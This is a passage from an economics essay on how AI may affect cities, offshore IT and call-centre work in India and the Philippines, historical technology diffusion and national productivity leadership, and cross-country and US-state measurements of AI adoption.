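The Covid-19 pandemic tested Cairncross's idea by forcing many people to work at home. Americans worked at home on about 7% of paid days in 2019 and on more than a quarter of them by 2023. Most people who could work at home did so for only part of the week, so they still had to live within reach of an office. As a result, many people and businesses in the largest American cities moved from the centre to the suburbs, but far fewer left the region.

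Research teams also have reason to stay close together. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), whose work Goff describes, examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that remote teams were consistently less likely than teams in one place to make breakthroughs. Goff nevertheless expects AI to weaken cities, although the internet did not. The internet connects people with one another, and the best people to learn from are often still in big cities, but AI can supply some of their knowledge directly. Goff predicts that the link between a city's size and its output per person will be measurably weaker by 2035, so it is too early to say whether the prediction is right.

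### Why office work moved to India and the Philippines

Most well-paid work stayed in or near the big American cities, but much routine work left. In the late 1990s Moss observed in *Cityscape*, the American housing department's journal, that some cities were losing headquarters and factories while others attracted back offices and customer service centres. Companies soon found that they could put these offices abroad.

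Companies moved office work to India for its low wages. Wages there had long been low, but connecting an Indian office to a client had become cheaper. India's government set up software parks from 1991, with satellite links and tax exemptions for exporters. In the late 1990s, investors financed far more undersea fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and after the technology crash of 2000–01 its owners sold capacity cheaply. The first large orders came from Western companies that needed thousands of programmers to check old software for dates that would fail in the year 2000. The Philippines offered tax breaks in special economic zones from 1995 and had many graduates who spoke English with an accent Americans found familiar.

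The work also had to be something buyers could specify in writing, as they could specify cotton yarn by telegraph. A client can write down what a program should do, which rules decide an insurance claim, or what to say to a customer whose bill is wrong. Such work needs no port or road, so it avoids the transport costs that kept many poor countries out of container trade. But it needs reliable power and many graduates, which is one reason it went to only a few low-wage countries.

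Friedman took the title of his book from a conversation with Nandan Nilekani, then head of the Indian software company Infosys. India's technology industry expected revenue of $315 billion in the financial year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports, according to *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) by Nasscom, the industry's association. Outlook Business puts the workforce at 5.95 million. The Philippine industry earned $40 billion in 2025 and employed about 1.9 million people, most of them in contact centres, the economist J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

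Exports on that scale have benefited poorer countries, but they have narrowed the income gap only a little. India has more than 500 million workers, so its technology industry employs about one in a hundred of them. The industry has also clustered, mostly in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and a few other big cities, for the same reasons that Marshall's machine shops did.

### How AI changes the value of low wages

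Foreign clients send work to both countries because wages there are lower. The saving shrinks when a task needs less labour. Suppose a customer's call takes ten minutes, and an agent costs 60 cents a minute in Ohio and 20 cents in Manila. Moving the call to Manila saves $4. If AI handles eight calls out of ten by itself, the average call takes two minutes of an agent's time, and moving it saves only 80 cents. At some point the saving no longer covers the cost of managing an overseas supplier, and the client may as well run the software itself.

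However, AI can also make workers abroad better at their jobs. Goff describes a study of about 5,000 customer support agents, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for new agents, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. A country where companies hire many beginners could therefore take on work that used to be too difficult for them. But a beginner in Ohio can use the same assistant, so the tool by itself gives the Philippines no lasting advantage.

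Who keeps the savings from AI depends on how suppliers charge. Indian firms traditionally sold hours of work. If AI lets 70 programmers do the work of 100, a client who pays by the hour pays 30% less, and the supplier's revenue falls by the same amount. A supplier that charges for results can keep the savings, but only until a rival with the same AI offers a lower price. By Teece's rule, the profit should go to whoever owns something scarce. These firms' scarce assets are mainly their knowledge of a client's systems and the client's trust.

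### Indian software firms in 2026

The first evidence that AI is taking work away from India's IT firms comes from prices. In IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026), Anuj Sethi of the rating agency Crisil said AI had begun to challenge the firms' traditional revenue model because clients were renegotiating contracts and pressing for lower prices. Crisil expects weak growth until March 2028, after a slowdown that has lasted four years. Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026) reports that Nasscom, which is usually optimistic, acknowledged in November that AI could shrink the markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres.

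Investors have taken the threat seriously. Gaurav Vasu, head of the research firm UnearthInsight, said in October that shares in Indian IT companies were recovering but still down 30 to 40%. Share prices reflect expectations, though, and much of the loss investors feared has not happened.

Vasu is more hopeful. In *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (Business Standard, 2026), he said that AI had reduced prices and revenue for traditional work but had also helped firms protect their profit margins, and that banks and technology companies were still spending more with them. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest firm, kept its operating margin at 24% in the July–September quarter, and Infosys at 21%. A weaker rupee accounts for some of this, because the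 firms earn dollars and pay most of their wages in rupees.

Sales of AI services are growing fast, but they may be replacing older business more than adding to it. EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026) reports that TCS had quarterly revenue of $7.64 billion, up 2.4% from a year earlier, or about $0.7 billion annualized. Its annualized AI revenue was $3.1 billion. Unless that figure was already about $2.4 billion a year earlier, the rest of TCS's business has shrunk. Firms also define AI revenue differently and have an incentive to define it generously.

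The hiring figures support both sides. The five largest firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But the 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The 2026 gain is also small for firms with more than a million employees between them, and new graduates usually join at this time of year.

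The kinds of jobs are changing faster than the total. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms were laying off more people than they replaced, especially those with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic support. She attributes this to AI doing routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, security and specialized engineering rose about 16% from a year earlier, while overall IT hiring fell 3%. Many of the laid-off workers may not have the skills for the new jobs.

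Revenue across the whole Indian technology industry grew by 6.1% in the year to March 2026, and the workforce grew by 2.3%. The industry grew faster than its best-known exporters partly because foreign companies have been opening their own offices in India, known as global capability centres. Some buyers are taking work back from Indian suppliers but keeping it in India, which hurts firms such as TCS much more than the country.

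### Philippine call centres in 2026

The Philippines has more to lose because a larger share of its work is answering questions. Its contact centres and related services still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million. But revenue growth slowed from 9.2% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and employment growth slowed from 8.2% to 4.4%, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026).

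In July 2026 the industry's association cut the targets for 2028 that it had set in 2022. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) gives the two scenarios that replaced them, and dividing revenue by workers allows a comparison:

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
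| 2028, old target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The association has mainly lowered its forecast of how much work clients will send, not of how many people that work will need. In the slower scenario, revenue rises while jobs fall, as they might with automation, but revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in all three forecasts, including the one from 2022, when few people had used generative AI. AI could still be responsible for the cut if clients now handle more calls with their own software or if AI has lowered the price of each call. Punongbayan has a simpler explanation for part of the cut, which is that the old jobs target was probably too ambitious anyway because it would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025.

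Employment totals may also hide some losses, because Philippine law lets employers suspend workers for up to six months without formally ending their jobs, a practice called "floating status". Ammachchi reports claims that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers after its client Verizon ended a contract. This is evidence that clients can withdraw work quickly, but not that AI replaced the workers. Meanwhile, more than a dozen foreign outsourcing companies expanded in the Philippines in the year to July 2026, and one of them, Concentrix, expected to create 4,000 jobs at one new site.

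The American government may bring some of the work back even if AI does not. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill would discourage companies from sending calls abroad, and the Federal Communications Commission has made its own proposals. Punongbayan thinks the prospect of new rules could already be leading clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines. Such delays would be hard to distinguish from the effects of automation in the hiring figures.

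## How nations and industrial cities won and lost the lead

The internet gave India and the Philippines large export industries, but both remain far poorer than the United States. Among large countries, the leader in productivity has rarely changed. Britain led for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States overtook it around 1900 and has led since.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied both countries' rise and Japan's failed challenge in the late twentieth century. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had been looking for lessons about the AI rivalry, and that the evidence from all three cases pointed away from the usual explanation. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares that explanation with his own.

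### Two accounts of how a country takes the lead

The usual explanation is leading-sector theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized, according to an IMF review (2024) of Ding's book. In this theory, a country pulls ahead by dominating a fast-growing new industry, such as cotton textiles in 1800 or electronics in 1980. It innovates first, keeps its rivals out and earns high profits from exports. Ding argues that a country pulls ahead by using a general-purpose technology in more of its economy than its rivals do, whoever invented it.

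Simple arithmetic supports Ding's view. If a new industry produces 5% of a country's output and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it raises the whole country's productivity by about 0.5% a year. A technology that raises productivity by only 1% a year, but in industries that make up 80% of output, adds 0.8% a year.

The two accounts also disagree about when the gains come and whose skills they depend on. If leading sectors decide the outcome, the gains should come early, while the country has the industry almost to itself, and depend on its best scientists. Ding expects the gains to take decades and to depend on large numbers of ordinary engineers, who can adapt a machine to a brewery or a railway workshop. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

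### Britain and the first industrial revolution

Britain dominated cotton textiles and mechanized more of its economy than any rival, so it fits both accounts. Ding argues that the breadth mattered more. France was at least Britain's equal in science, but Britain had more people who could build and repair machinery. In 1799, for example, Nicolas-Louis Robert patented a machine in France that made paper in a continuous sheet, and within a few years the English engineer Bryan Donkin had made it usable in mills. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Daniel Drezner summarizes Ding's argument that British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and businessmen. Mechanics' institutes gave working men evening lectures.

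The gains from steam power came decades after cotton took off, which also fits Ding's account. But most mechanics' institutes opened in the 1820s or later, when Britain was already ahead, so they may have been as much a result of mechanization as a cause. Apprenticeship is far older, which makes it a more plausible cause.

In *The Death and Life of Great British Cities*, Heblich, Nagy and colleagues (2025) describe the cause of Britain's lead as not completely settled and single out two influential explanations. Joel Mokyr credits respect for inventors and a growing stock of useful skills, which is close to Ding's view. Robert Allen argues that foreign demand raised British wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. If Allen is right, France had less reason to mechanize, however many mechanics it had. Revolution and more than twenty years of war between 1792 and 1815 also disrupted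 France's trade.

### The United States overtakes Britain

The economic historian Stephen Broadberry estimates that output per worker in the United States was about 10% below Britain's in 1870 and about 18% above it by 1910. Over the same years Germany's rose from about 60% of Britain's to about 75%.

Germany is a difficult case for leading-sector theory. German companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes before the First World War, and German universities trained many of the best chemists. According to Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, Ding's answer is that the Americans did more to apply basic chemical processes across many industries. Distilling and filtering, for instance, are useful in refining oil, making paper and processing sugar.

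Ding puts most weight on machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. Accurate ones let factories make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American gunmakers developed the method, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted it. According to Ding, American industry used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry by 1907.

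The skills to use it were also widespread. From 1862 Congress gave the states public land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts", and engineers' associations agreed on common standards for screws and other parts. Britain still trained most of its engineers on the job, but Germany had excellent technical universities, so engineering education alone cannot explain why the United States did better than both.

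Electricity came too late to explain the change of lead, although it widened the gap in the 1920s.

Broadberry's estimates raise a harder problem for Ding. American factory workers already produced nearly twice as much as British ones in 1870, and the ratio had barely changed by 1910. The United States overtook Britain mainly because its service industries improved and its workers left farming for more productive jobs. Machine tools may have helped by making typewriters and cash registers cheap, but that is a much less direct route than through factories. Machine tools therefore explain the American lead in manufacturing better than the timing of the overall lead.

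Population mattered too. The United States grew from about 40 million people in 1870 to 97 million in 1913, while Britain grew from 31 million to 46 million. An expensive specialized machine pays for itself sooner in a bigger market, so American firms had more reason to buy one. The United States also had plentiful coal, iron ore, copper and oil. Machine tools could therefore have spread widely there because of the country's size and resources, and not only because it trained the right engineers.

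War explains this case less well. The United States was more productive than Britain before 1914, but the First World War did much to turn that advantage into financial power, leaving Britain with large debts to the United States.

### Japan's lead in electronics

By the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half the world's semiconductors and most of its video recorders. In the first half of the 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level, and its total output 71%, according to figures Ding cites in his reply. Leading-sector theory implied that Japan would soon overtake the United States, but Japan fell back.

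Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely in the United States. American universities had been setting up computer science departments since the 1960s, and their graduates worked in banks, shops and insurers as well as computer companies. Japan excelled at making electronics but was slower to use computers in services, which employ most workers in rich countries. American output per hour grew about twice as fast from 1995 to 2004 as from 1973 to 1995. Ding also tests the link between software engineering skills and computer use in a wider set of countries, which makes this the best supported of his three cases.

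David Kang, another of the reviewers, thinks Japan never had a realistic chance because its population was much too small. He puts it at about a third of America's, but it was about half. Japan would still have needed about twice America's output per person to match its total output. Ding replies that he is comparing productivity among existing great powers, and that Japan was one by his measure, which combines economic size with efficiency. The reply is fair as far as productivity goes, since a smaller country can lead in output per worker.

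Kang's other objection is stronger. Japan's economy grew by only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, which he blames on complacency and a failure to reform. A crash in share and property prices had also left Japanese banks with bad loans that took more than a decade to clear. Such slow growth would have hurt productivity no matter how many programmers Japan had trained.

### How much three cases can settle

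| Period | Dominated a new industry | Spread the technology most widely | Most productive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain, in cotton | Britain, in machinery | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Germany, in chemicals | United States, in machine tools | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Japan, in electronics | United States, in computing | United States |

Ding's account and the usual one differ only on the last two cases, and the United States won both. It was the largest rich market in the world in both periods, so market size fits the table as well as diffusion does. So does any other advantage the country had from 1870 to 2000, such as its universities, natural resources or openness to immigrants.

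Drezner objects that historians can recognize a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, which makes Ding's theory hard to use in advance. Ding answers that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early, for example by counting how many fields of patents mention them. Wei and Solingen raise a similar problem with skills. The institutions that mattered were evening lectures in one period and computer science degrees in another, and Ding does not say beforehand which kinds will work. A historian could therefore find a suitable institution in whichever country won. Ding concedes that the institutions' form changed, but says that they always gave more people the engineering knowledge a technology required.

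Drezner also complains that politics is missing. This gap is clear in Japan's case, because in 1986 the American government pressed Japan into an agreement to raise the price of its chips and buy more foreign ones.

Even with these weaknesses, the cases are evidence against the usual account, because Germany and Japan both dominated important new industries without taking the lead. It is less certain that wide use of a technology put the United States ahead.

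### Technologies that arrived sooner but did less

Ding compares rich rivals with each other. The best evidence on the gap between rich and poor countries comes from Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), which follows 25 technologies, from the mechanical spindle to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. It separates the *adoption lag*, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the *intensity of use*, how much the country uses it once it arrives.

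Records often begin long after a technology arrived, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the shape of its growth. In simplified form, their curve is

log(use) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − τ − *D*) + an adjustment for income

where *t* is the year, τ the year of invention and *D* the adoption lag, so that *t* − τ − *D* is the number of years since arrival. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ten years after arrival it adds *c*/10 a year to growth, and after fifty years only *c*/50. If growth is slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. Once the curve allows for the arrival date and for income, the remaining difference in level, which appears in *a*, gives the intensity of use.

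Their fitted trends imply the following for technologies invented at either end of the period:

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Years to reach Western countries | 37 | 11 |
| Years to reach other countries | 79 | 14 |
| Intensity of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 24% |

The gap in arrival times almost closed, but the gap in use more than doubled in proportion. Individual technologies vary a good deal around this trend. For example, average intensity of use across all the countries in the data was 27% of the Western level for cars but 55% for personal computers, which are newer.

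These differences are large enough to explain much of the modern income gap. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends into a growth model, the income gap grew by a factor of 2.95, compared with 3.9 in reality. They conclude that technology accounts for about three-quarters of the divergence.

They then held one trend fixed at a time. If the gap in use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820, because faster arrival of technology would by then have undone the nineteenth-century divergence. If adoption lags had stayed fixed instead, the income gap would have widened by a factor of 3.5. Late arrival and light use contributed about equally to the divergence before 1900, but after that light use was responsible. A poor country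 could therefore get each new technology with a shorter delay than the last and still fall further behind because it used the technology less.

The model does not explain why poorer countries used technologies less, and low income is one reason. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income by assuming that a country twice as rich wants twice as much of each technology. When they relax that assumption, the share of the divergence they explain falls from 75% to 67%. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Their "Western" group includes Japan, which was not rich in 1820, so the groups partly reflect which countries later succeeded.

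Mobile networks may have broken the pattern. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended the method to 31 technologies. It estimated that developing economies used 3G networks at 98% of the intensity of advanced economies, and 4G networks at 135%. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* gives practical reasons, including that mobile networks don't require wiring every building and that smartphones become affordable quickly.

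However, the figures for these networks count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage is closer to a measure of arrival than of use, and arrival was already converging. The same study puts the internet, which is also recent, at about 44%. The finding of convergence after 1990 is based on only three technologies, all mobile networks, so it is too early to conclude that digital technology has ended the divergence in use.

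### Why specialized industrial cities declined

While Britain was losing its lead, some of its industrial cities were losing theirs much faster than others. Bradford and Leeds, ten kilometres apart in Yorkshire, started out alike. In 1817 Bradford had about 7,800 workers and Leeds 11,600, and about 65% of each town's workers were in manufacturing. Bradford then specialized in worsted, a smooth woollen cloth, and its population grew from about 13,000 in 1800 to more than 100,000 in 1850. By 1900 it had 350 mills and processed two-thirds of the country's wool. Leeds made textiles, but also clothing, engines, pottery and printed goods.

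Today output per person is about 25% above the national average in Leeds and about 40% below it in Bradford. These figures exaggerate the difference in living standards, because commuters into Leeds add to its output but are not counted as residents, though a large gap would remain without their output.

Heblich and colleagues tested whether the contrast holds across England and Wales. They trained a neural network to find buildings on maps from about 1790 to 1830, used the results to identify 435 settlements that might have become cities, and measured each one's mix of industries in the 1881 census. They measured specialization with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each industry's share of jobs. A town with ten industries of equal size scores 0.10, while a town where one industry employs 40% of workers and nine others share the rest equally scores 0.20.

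That difference of 0.10 in 1881 made a city's firms about 24% less productive around 2020. This estimate compares firms in the same detailed industry with similar inputs, so it does not simply reflect the decline of cotton and wool everywhere. A city's size in 1881 had little effect.

Specialized towns might have had other disadvantages from the start. To account for this, the researchers predicted each town's specialization from its trades in about 1817, which they took from baptism records, and from the later national growth of each industry. A town that already had many wool workers was likely to become a wool town once demand for wool grew rapidly, whatever its other qualities. The method assumes that those early trades had no other lasting effect on the town. The researchers support this assumption with many controls but cannot prove it.

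The gains from clustering that Marshall described helped Bradford while demand for wool was growing. The writer Jane Jacobs argued in the 1960s that cities also need ideas to cross from one industry to another, but Bradford had few other industries. Its inventors patented almost entirely in textiles, while engineers in Leeds adapted improvements in textile machinery to locomotives and farm equipment. Patent records across the country also show that specialized towns produced fewer inventions, in fewer fields, and fewer inventions that combined industries.

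When demand for a town's main product fell, the workers, suppliers and knowledge that had made the town strong were all tied to the same shrinking business. In Heblich and colleagues' model, removing the long-run advantage of diverse cities cuts the productivity gap between the north and south of England and Wales from about 35% to 20%. They did not measure how much workers, suppliers and knowledge each contributed to the decline.

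The model also shows why towns specialize anyway. Specialization raises productivity at first and the harm comes decades later, so only a government that gives a lot of weight to future generations would choose diversity. Bradford's population grew almost eightfold in the fifty years to 1850, so a mill owner there had little reason to invest in anything but wool.

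## Which countries and regions use AI

Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries received each new technology sooner than the last but used it less, relative to Western countries. Researchers can follow the gap in AI use almost as it develops, because the companies that run the software record what people do with it. These records cover far more countries than any official survey, but each company can observe only part of AI use.

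### How researchers count users

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts from anonymous records of activity on its own software and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Misra, Wang and colleagues developed the method in *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), and it also accounts for AI use on phones. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, because Microsoft has less data on them and has to adjust more. Someone who asked a chatbot one question also counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

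For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues took a random sample of one million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from a week in August 2025 and used internet addresses to place each in a country. They counted conversations rather than people, so a heavy user counts many times. The sample leaves out rival products, businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, including China.

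Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly, but their results depend heavily on what they ask. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work. But in August 2025, only 9.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Both figures could be right, since an employee may use a chatbot to tidy up an email without the firm counting that as production.

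### Anthropic's usage index

To compare places of different sizes, Appel and colleagues calculate

usage index = share of all Claude use ÷ share of the working-age population

A country with an index of 1 uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. The United States had 21.6% of all use and an index of 3.62, so it must have had about 6% of the working-age population in the comparison. That is higher than its share of the world's working-age population, which is nearer 4%, because the comparison leaves out more than a billion people, most of them probably in China.

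Singapore's index was 4.57 and Canada's 2.91, while India's was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. The average working-age Singaporean therefore had about 17 times as many conversations with Claude as the average working-age Indian.

Across countries, 1% more output per working-age person was associated with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. A country ten times as rich as another therefore uses Claude about five times as much per person, so use is less unequal than income. The calculation excludes countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample, including poor countries where hardly anyone uses Claude, which probably makes income look less important than it is.

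Anthropic's index and Microsoft's estimates for about the same time give quite different rankings:

| Country | Claude usage index, August 2025 | Share of working-age people using any generative AI, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | 36.1% |
| Singapore | 4.57 | 60.9% |
| South Korea | 3.73 | 30.7% |
| United States | 3.62 | 28.3% |
| Canada | 2.91 | 35.0% |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 | 38.9% |
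| France | 1.94 | 44.0% |
| Germany | 1.84 | 28.6% |

People in France were much more likely than Americans to use some form of AI, but used Claude only about half as much. The French may prefer other chatbots. Programmers also accounted for much of Claude's use, and they can have dozens of conversations a day. Microsoft's ranking, which put the United States 24th, therefore measures how many Americans had tried AI but is a poor guide to how much work they did with it.

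### Handing over whole tasks

Appel and colleagues also sorted conversations by how people worked with Claude. They call it automation when the user hands over a task and takes the result, perhaps after a correction or two, and augmentation when the user asks for explanations, works through drafts with Claude or has it check something.

Countries that used Claude less handed over whole tasks more often, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in what each country used it for. The adjustment matters because people often delegate coding, which made up more than half of Indian use but about a third of use worldwide. The researchers calculated how much automation each country's mix of tasks would produce if its users behaved like the world average, and studied only the difference from that. After this adjustment, each extra point on the usage index was associated with about three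 percentage points less automation.

Researchers guessed that the early adopters in each country might delegate more to AI. Later evidence makes this less likely. Anthropic (March 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users and found that the longer-standing users delegated less.

### What changed by 2026

Differences between countries in Claude use per person hardly changed between August and November 2025, according to the January edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026). They had grown slightly by February 2026, according to the March edition, which has the latest comparison between countries. If every country had the same population, the 20 with the highest use per person would have accounted for 48% of all use in February, up from 45% in August. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) instead examines what people produce with Claude, at what hours they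 use it and how they expect AI to affect their jobs.

Microsoft's figures show that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). The United States reached 33% but stayed in 21st place after climbing from 24th in the previous quarter.

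Microsoft divides the world into a Global North, made up mostly of rich countries, and a Global South, made up mostly of poorer ones. Adding the ratio between them to its figures gives:

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
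| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft emphasizes that the gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between the two has barely changed, and the number of users grew by about 5% in both groups in the latest quarter. If both kept growing at the same rate, the gap in percentage points would widen until the North began to run out of new users.

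Internet access accounts for much of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives usage rates of roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which reduces the North's lead from 1.8 times to 1.3 times. Misra and colleagues also see considerable unmet demand among people in poorer countries who are already connected.

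Language is another obstacle, and one that AI developers themselves can remove. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training AI. This holds even after adjusting for income and internet access. Better models may already be increasing use in Asia. AI systems' scores on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% to more than 90%, and in the second quarter of 2026 the share of people using AI rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan and from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea. Microsoft credits the models, although Japan's government was also promoting AI at the time.

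AI use is growing just as fast in some poorer Asian countries. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and 25% in Vietnam. But these countries started from low levels, and even after another increase, only 13.4% of people in Thailand used AI.

### How fast AI has spread

Microsoft says people have adopted AI faster than any other technology in history. In the United States, electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, and the personal computer took about 20 years after 1981 to reach most homes. Appel and colleagues report that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

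These comparisons favor AI because a chatbot runs on phones, computers and networks that people already had, whereas a farm needed new wires before it could use electricity. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people still lack the electricity, internet connection or computing that AI requires, and AI will reach them only as fast as those older technologies do. One question to a chatbot is also enough to make someone an AI user, whereas a household connected to the grid used electricity every day. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, AI has arrived very quickly, but how intensively each country will use it is still uncertain.

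### Are the lagging American states catching up?

Anthropic calculates the same index for American states, comparing each with the country as a whole. In August 2025 the District of Columbia had the highest score, at 3.82, followed by Utah at 3.78, although some of Utah's use looked like coordinated abuse of the service. California scored 2.13. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs explains nearly two-thirds of the differences between states, while income explains less than half.

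The states grew more alike over the next three months. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally per person and approaches 1 when a single state does nearly all the using, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Anthropic used a simple model to estimate when the differences would disappear:

index now = (index three months ago)^β

If β is 1, each state's index stays the same, and the further β falls below 1, the faster every index moves towards 1. Anthropic's simplest estimate of β was 0.77, which would take a state with an index of 2 down to about 1.7 in three months and 1.5 in six. For earlier technologies, β was closer to 0.99, and at that rate the same state would still have an index of 1.4 after 17 years.

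Part of that apparent speed comes from chance. A state that happened to score high in the August sample would probably score lower in November, even if its residents' habits had not changed. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August use from its mix of occupations, which sampling luck does not affect. The estimate of β rose to between 0.86 and 0.89, and Anthropic concluded that states could reach equal use in two to five years. With data up to February 2026, it revised this to five to nine years, still far less than the half-century that Kalyani and colleagues estimate jobs in new technologies take to spread across the country.

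There is also reason to doubt that heavy users are losing their lead. Anthropic's state figures cover its chat service but not the separate channel that carries most coding done with its programming tool, Claude Code, and coding has been moving to that channel. The places that lead the index have the most programmers, so their measured use would fall even if those programmers were using Claude more than ever. More casual users also joined the chat service around February. Some of the convergence may therefore only reflect people everywhere asking Claude casual questions, such as those about recipes and sports results.

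### Mid-sized cities or technology centres

Forecasters disagree about which American cities will gain from AI. The economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy asked in a 2024 paper whether Savannah, a city of about 150,000 people in Georgia, could be the next San Francisco. They expect AI to reduce demand for the college-educated office workers who are concentrated in the most expensive cities, and they expect cheaper places with educated workers to attract people and businesses. Goff similarly predicts that AI will weaken the link between a city's size and its output per person.

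Research on earlier technologies by Kalyani and colleagues and by RFBerlin suggests instead that the existing centres will keep the best jobs. Anthropic's figures cannot show which forecast is right, because a state contains both kinds of city and because using a chatbot in Savannah does not bring an AI company there. Both could also prove right if office workers everywhere use AI while the firms that develop it stay around San Francisco, much as happened with the internet.

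### Use and productivity

Chaar and colleagues calculate a country's gain from AI using three quantities, only one of which is how widely AI is used. The number of users can matter less than how much each of them gains. If 60% of workers in one country use AI and save 1% of their time, that country saves 0.6% of all working time. If 30% of workers in another country use it and save 5%, that country saves 1.5%.

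In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude's chat service were personal rather than for work or study. Personal use is more common in rich countries, while people in poor ones more often use Claude for coursework, so part of the rich countries' lead in use has little to do with economic output. But business software that calls on Claude directly is mostly for work, and Anthropic does not break that use down by country. If companies in rich countries do most of it, the chat figures understate those countries' lead in using AI for work.

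Starting early could bring benefits beyond the extra use if people get better at using AI with practice. Users who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about four percentage points higher than newer users, even when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks with the same models in the same countries. Experience may explain the gap, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving the more successful ones. The success rates also rely on Claude's own judgments of which conversations succeeded.

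The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that countries differ most in their ability to turn access into productivity, and attributes this to weak power supplies, data, skills, management and institutions. Access to a free chatbot doesn't easily fix these weaknesses. For instance, a firm that keeps its records on paper has little data an AI system can use.

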